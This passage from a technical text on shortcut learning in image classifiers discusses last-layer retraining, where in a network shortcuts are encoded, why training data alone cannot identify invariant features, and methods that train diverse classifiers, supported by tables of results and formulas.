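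Weight decay had a similar effect. On CelebA, the encoder trained without it had the worst classifier before last-layer retraining and the best one after. A poor worst-group score before retraining is therefore not a good reason to discard an encoder.

The choice of base model mattered more. A large ConvNeXt, pretrained on ImageNet-22k and then on ordinary ImageNet, reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA with a new final layer. On three of the four image datasets (all except a set of chest X-rays), networks with higher ordinary accuracy also had higher worst-group accuracy after retraining.

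Results on Waterbirds also depend on pretraining, so CelebA provides better evidence that a network can learn a core feature from data that contain a shortcut. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and never trained on Waterbirds reached 88.2% with a new final layer, so its encoder could already recognise the birds. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained from random weights instead, last-layer retraining reached only 53.9% on Waterbirds, which has about 4,800 training images, but 85.0% on the much larger CelebA.

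### When a new final layer cannot help

A new final layer cannot recover a feature that the encoder has fully suppressed, and it could have done little to recover the unused hard feature in Hermann and Lampinen's binary lists.

The loss is more gradual with coloured digits. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to sort digits into five classes, each usually shown in its own colour. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent.

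| How often colour matched the class | Original classifier | New final layer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1 | 93.8 |
| 95% | 40.8 | 91.6 |
| 99.5% | 0.0 | 80.4 |
| 100% | 0.0 | 77.3 |

The network scored 94.5% when colour and class were not linked. When they were perfectly linked, a new final layer brought accuracy back to only 77%, about 17 points lower, probably because the encoder represented shape less well.

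As with any probe, a high score after retraining has to be compared with a baseline. The researchers used images with an easy digit (0 or 1) above a harder picture. For the baseline, they trained a network on the easy digits alone, then fitted a new final layer to recognise the harder pictures. This baseline reached 92.5% when the harder pictures were other digits, 92.1% when they were clothes and 61.4% when they were cars and trucks.

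When the two halves of each image always matched in training, last-layer retraining on the full network reached 99% accuracy for the harder digits, clearly above the control. For the clothes and vehicles, it did about as well as the control, so there was no sign that the network had learned anything specific to them. When the halves matched in 95% or 99% of the images, retraining did better than the control on all three datasets.

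For the dog detector, four measurements on images with random digits distinguish these cases:

- the accuracy $a$ of the original classifier
- its accuracy $r$ with a new final layer
- the accuracy $k$ of a new final layer on a control encoder, either untrained or trained on the digits alone
- the accuracy $c$ of a network trained without the shortcut.

If $a = 50\%$, $r = 93\%$, $k = 65\%$ and $c = 95\%$, the original layer gave the digit more weight than the dog, and the new layer has solved most of the problem. If $r$ is only 66% instead, the encoder learned almost nothing usable about the dog, and fixing the problem requires changing how the encoder is trained. A nonlinear probe can then show whether the information is present in another form.

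Texture bias lies partly in the final layer and partly in the encoder. Fitting a new final layer on images with altered textures raised an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50's shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on those images produced a shape bias of 81.4%.

### Where networks lose the core feature

*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* divides networks into six blocks and measures how each contributes to shortcut learning. The method trains one network on clean data and another on data with a shortcut, then combines blocks from the two kinds of training. If $E$ is the error on clean test images, the contributions of the first $k$ blocks are

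$$\text{encoding}_k = E(\text{all shortcut}) - E(\text{first } k \text{ clean, rest shortcut}),$$

$$\text{forgetting}_k = E(\text{first } k \text{ shortcut, rest clean}) - E(\text{all clean}).$$

The first measures how much the early blocks increase the later blocks' use of the shortcut. The second measures the damage that remains when the later blocks train on clean data. The blocks train in parallel, so the later ones can adapt as the earlier ones change.

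One experiment, much like the stamped photographs, blended an MNIST digit into the corner of each CIFAR-10 picture, and the digit matched the object class in 127 of every 128 training images. This raised a pretrained ResNet-18's error on clean test images from 4.3% to 25.3%. The table shows what percentage of that increase each additional block contributed.

| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Final layer |
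|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding the shortcut | 2.4 | 10.5 | 26.1 | 45.6 | 15.7 | 0.1 |
| Forgetting the core feature | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 19.3 | 76.1 |

About 16 of the 21 extra points of error come from the final layer, and training that layer on clean images removes them. The other five come from earlier blocks. Across three datasets and four architectures, the final layer's share of the forgetting ranged from 67% to 88%. This is consistent with both the success and the limits of last-layer retraining. "Forgetting" is a slightly misleading term for the final layer's share, though, because this layer can fail to use a feature that the encoder still represents.

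Encoding generally came before forgetting, but it did not always happen in the first few blocks. On CelebA, where the shortcut was gender, the fifth block contributed about 60% of the encoding. No single block accounted for the whole effect in any of the main experiments. When only one of the ResNet-18's blocks came from training with the shortcut and the rest were trained on clean images, forgetting never exceeded 5.1%, presumably because the other blocks compensated.

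A network can lose a feature before its final layer, so reading from earlier layers may help recover it. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) fitted a new classifier to selected features from all layers and reported significantly better worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. Retraining the layers themselves on a small balanced set is riskier. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the whole last block from scratch, accuracy on CelebA fell from 88.3% to 83.0%.

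### Why the training data cannot settle the choice

Last-layer retraining works because the balanced set adds information that the original training set lacks. Suppose every photograph of a dog in the original set contains a 3 and every photograph of a truck contains an 8. Labelling the photographs by object or by digit then produces the same training set. But a new photograph of a dog with an 8 belongs with the dogs under the first rule and with the trucks under the second. A training procedure that uses only the labelled photographs gives the same answer under both rules, so it is wrong under one of them.

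Preferring simple or complex features does not avoid this problem, because either preference adds an assumption about which feature the labels refer to. Choosing the dog is sensible because people usually want object detectors, but that knowledge comes from outside the training set.

Unequal predictivity does not settle the matter either. In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) look for invariant features, whose relation to the label stays the same across environments, such as different hospitals or years. They define these features as the direct causes of the label. In their example, shape and colour each have two values, and the data are split equally between two environments. The table shows how often each feature matches the label in two possible worlds.

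| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A: shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| World A: colour | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| World B: shape | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| World B: colour | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Shape is invariant in world A and colour is invariant in world B, but the mixed data have the same distribution in both. Shape and colour both match the label in 63.75% of examples, only shape matches in 11.25%, only colour in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%. Even unlimited mixed data would not distinguish the two worlds, but knowing which environment each example came from is enough to identify the invariant feature.

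The general theorem starts from a distribution of inputs and labels $P(X, Y)$, with invariant features $X_v$ and spurious features $X_s$. It shows that there is another division into $X_v'$ and $X_s'$ that produces the same distribution, with

$$X_v' \ne X_v \quad \text{and} \quad X_v' \cap X_s \ne \emptyset.$$

In the second division, some of the originally spurious features count as invariant, so a method that uses only $P(X, Y)$ needs a further assumption to choose between the two divisions.

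Lin and colleagues also built both worlds from coloured handwritten digits. The unstable feature matched the label in only 10% of the test images. The table shows test accuracy in per cent.

| Method | World A (shape is stable) | World B (colour is stable) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| EIIL, which infers environments from a first classifier | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| Learning from Failure, which emphasises a first classifier's errors | 21.2 | 74.2 |
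| Invariant risk minimisation, given the environments | 66.4 | 84.7 |

EIIL assumes that the first classifier relies on the unstable feature. This holds in world A but not in world B, where the method discards the feature it should keep. Such methods can still be useful when there are good reasons to believe their assumptions.

ZIN itself replaces environment labels with extra information about each example, such as its date or location. It uses this information to divide the data into environments and then minimises

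$$R(\omega, \Phi) + \lambda \sum_k \left[R_k(\omega, \Phi) - \min_{\omega_k} R_k(\omega_k, \Phi)\right],$$

where $\Phi$ selects the features, $\omega$ contains the weights of a classifier for all environments, and $\omega_k$ those of a classifier for environment $k$ alone. $R$ is the total loss and $R_k$ the part of it from environment $k$. The penalty is positive if a separate classifier would do better in some environment.

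In world A, using shape alone incurs no penalty. Using both features lowers the ordinary cross-entropy by 0.21 nats compared with shape alone, but adds a penalty of about $0.009\lambda$ nats. Shape alone therefore has the lower total loss only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 24, even though the correct environments are known.

The extra information must add nothing about the label beyond what the invariant features provide, and it must make it possible to divide the data into groups across which each spurious feature's relationship to the label varies. In a test on CelebA, the label was smiling and the shortcut was gender. The method received other annotations, such as "young" and "eyeglasses". Its accuracy in the worst test condition was 47.6% with one annotation and 67.3% with seven, compared with 75.0% for invariant risk minimisation with gender labels.

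### Training several classifiers and choosing later

Instead of choosing a feature before training, one can train several classifiers that rely on different features and choose between them afterwards. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, train classifiers $g_1, g_2, \dots$ together by minimising

$$\sum_i L(g_i) + \lambda \sum_{i \ne j} \sum_x \nabla g_i(x) \cdot \nabla g_j(x),$$

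where $L$ is the ordinary loss and $\nabla g_i(x)$ shows how the output for the predicted class changes with each input value. If two classifiers respond to the same pixels in the same way, their gradients align and the penalty is large.

The researchers tested this on collages of four pictures, each of which predicted the label. They trained 32 classifiers and measured how well the best of them could predict the label from each picture. The table shows accuracy in per cent, where chance is 50.

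| Training | Handwritten digit | House number | Clothing | CIFAR-10 photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, different random starts | 99.7 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 50.1 |
| With the gradient penalty | 95.6 | 81.8 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| Only this picture informative in training | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 |

Ordinary classifiers trained from different random starts all relied on the handwritten digit. With the penalty, each of the other pictures was used by some of the classifiers. The gains were smaller on photographs of human activities, where the best classifier's accuracy rose from 64.9% to 67.1%. These figures assume a perfect choice among the classifiers, since the researchers picked the best ones using the test data. The method also doesn't guarantee that any classifier will rely only on the core feature. If there are too few classifiers, one may combine the core feature with a shortcut, and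 if there are too many, several may each learn only part of it.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, use unlabelled images from the intended use to make the classifiers differ. One encoder feeds two or more final layers, called heads. Each head has to predict the training labels correctly, while a penalty makes the heads' predictions on the unlabelled images statistically independent. For heads $i$ and $j$ with predictions $\hat y_i$ and $\hat y_j$, the penalty is their mutual information,

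$$\sum_{a,b} p(\hat y_i = a, \hat y_j = b) \log \frac{p(\hat y_i = a, \hat y_j = b)}{p(\hat y_i = a)\,p(\hat y_j = b)}.$$

Suppose the unlabelled photographs contain equal numbers of dogs and trucks, each with a 3 or an 8 at random. The penalty is zero if one head classifies by digit and the other by object, and 0.69 nats if both classify by digit. It is also 0.69 nats if the two heads always give opposite answers, because both still depend on the same feature.

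The method works best when the features are close to independent in the unlabelled data. If the digit matches the object in 95% of the unlabelled photographs, a digit head and an object head have a penalty of 0.49 nats even though they have learned the right features.

In the second stage, the user labels a few images on which the heads disagree most and keeps the head that gets the most right. On a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird in training, the chosen head had a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%. An ordinary pair of classifiers reached 34.8%, or 36.0% with the same selection step. On versions of Waterbirds and CelebA with a perfect shortcut, the method did better with four labelled images than last-layer retraining did with 128, although last-layer retraining did not use the unlabelled images.

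Because the penalty acts during training, it can also help the encoder learn a feature that ordinary training would leave out. On images that paired digits with cars and trucks, the method reached over 75% accuracy with a perfect shortcut, whereas last-layer retraining did no better than the control trained on digits alone. On the standard version of CelebA, the method's worst-group accuracy was only 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for Just Train Twice tuned with group labels.

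In *Agree to Disagree*, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) also train several models that agree on the training data, but require them to disagree on data from a different distribution. Disagreement is a stronger requirement than independence. In the example with random digits, an object classifier and a digit classifier agree on half of the photographs, so forcing them to disagree on every photograph would make at least one wrong on some of them.

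### What can settle the choice

| Outside information | How to use it | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Group labels | Fit a new final layer on balanced groups | The groups leave out the shortcut, or the encoder has lost the core feature |
| Several environments | Keep features whose relation to the label is stable | The shortcut is equally reliable in every environment |
| Unlabelled data from the intended use | Train classifiers that differ on these examples | The features still coincide, or nobody can say which classifier is right |
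| A few labelled counterexamples | Choose between existing classifiers, or fit a new final layer if there are enough | No classifier uses the core feature, or the labels are unreliable |
| A person's knowledge of the task | Inspect heatmaps of the pixels each classifier uses | The features overlap in the image |

Choosing between two classifiers takes far fewer labels than fitting a new final layer. If one uses the digit and the other uses the object, a single correctly labelled photograph of a dog with an 8 is enough. If one label in ten is wrong, a majority vote over five such photographs picks the wrong classifier less than 1% of the time. Last-layer retraining is simpler when there are a few hundred counterexamples and the encoder passes the probe test.
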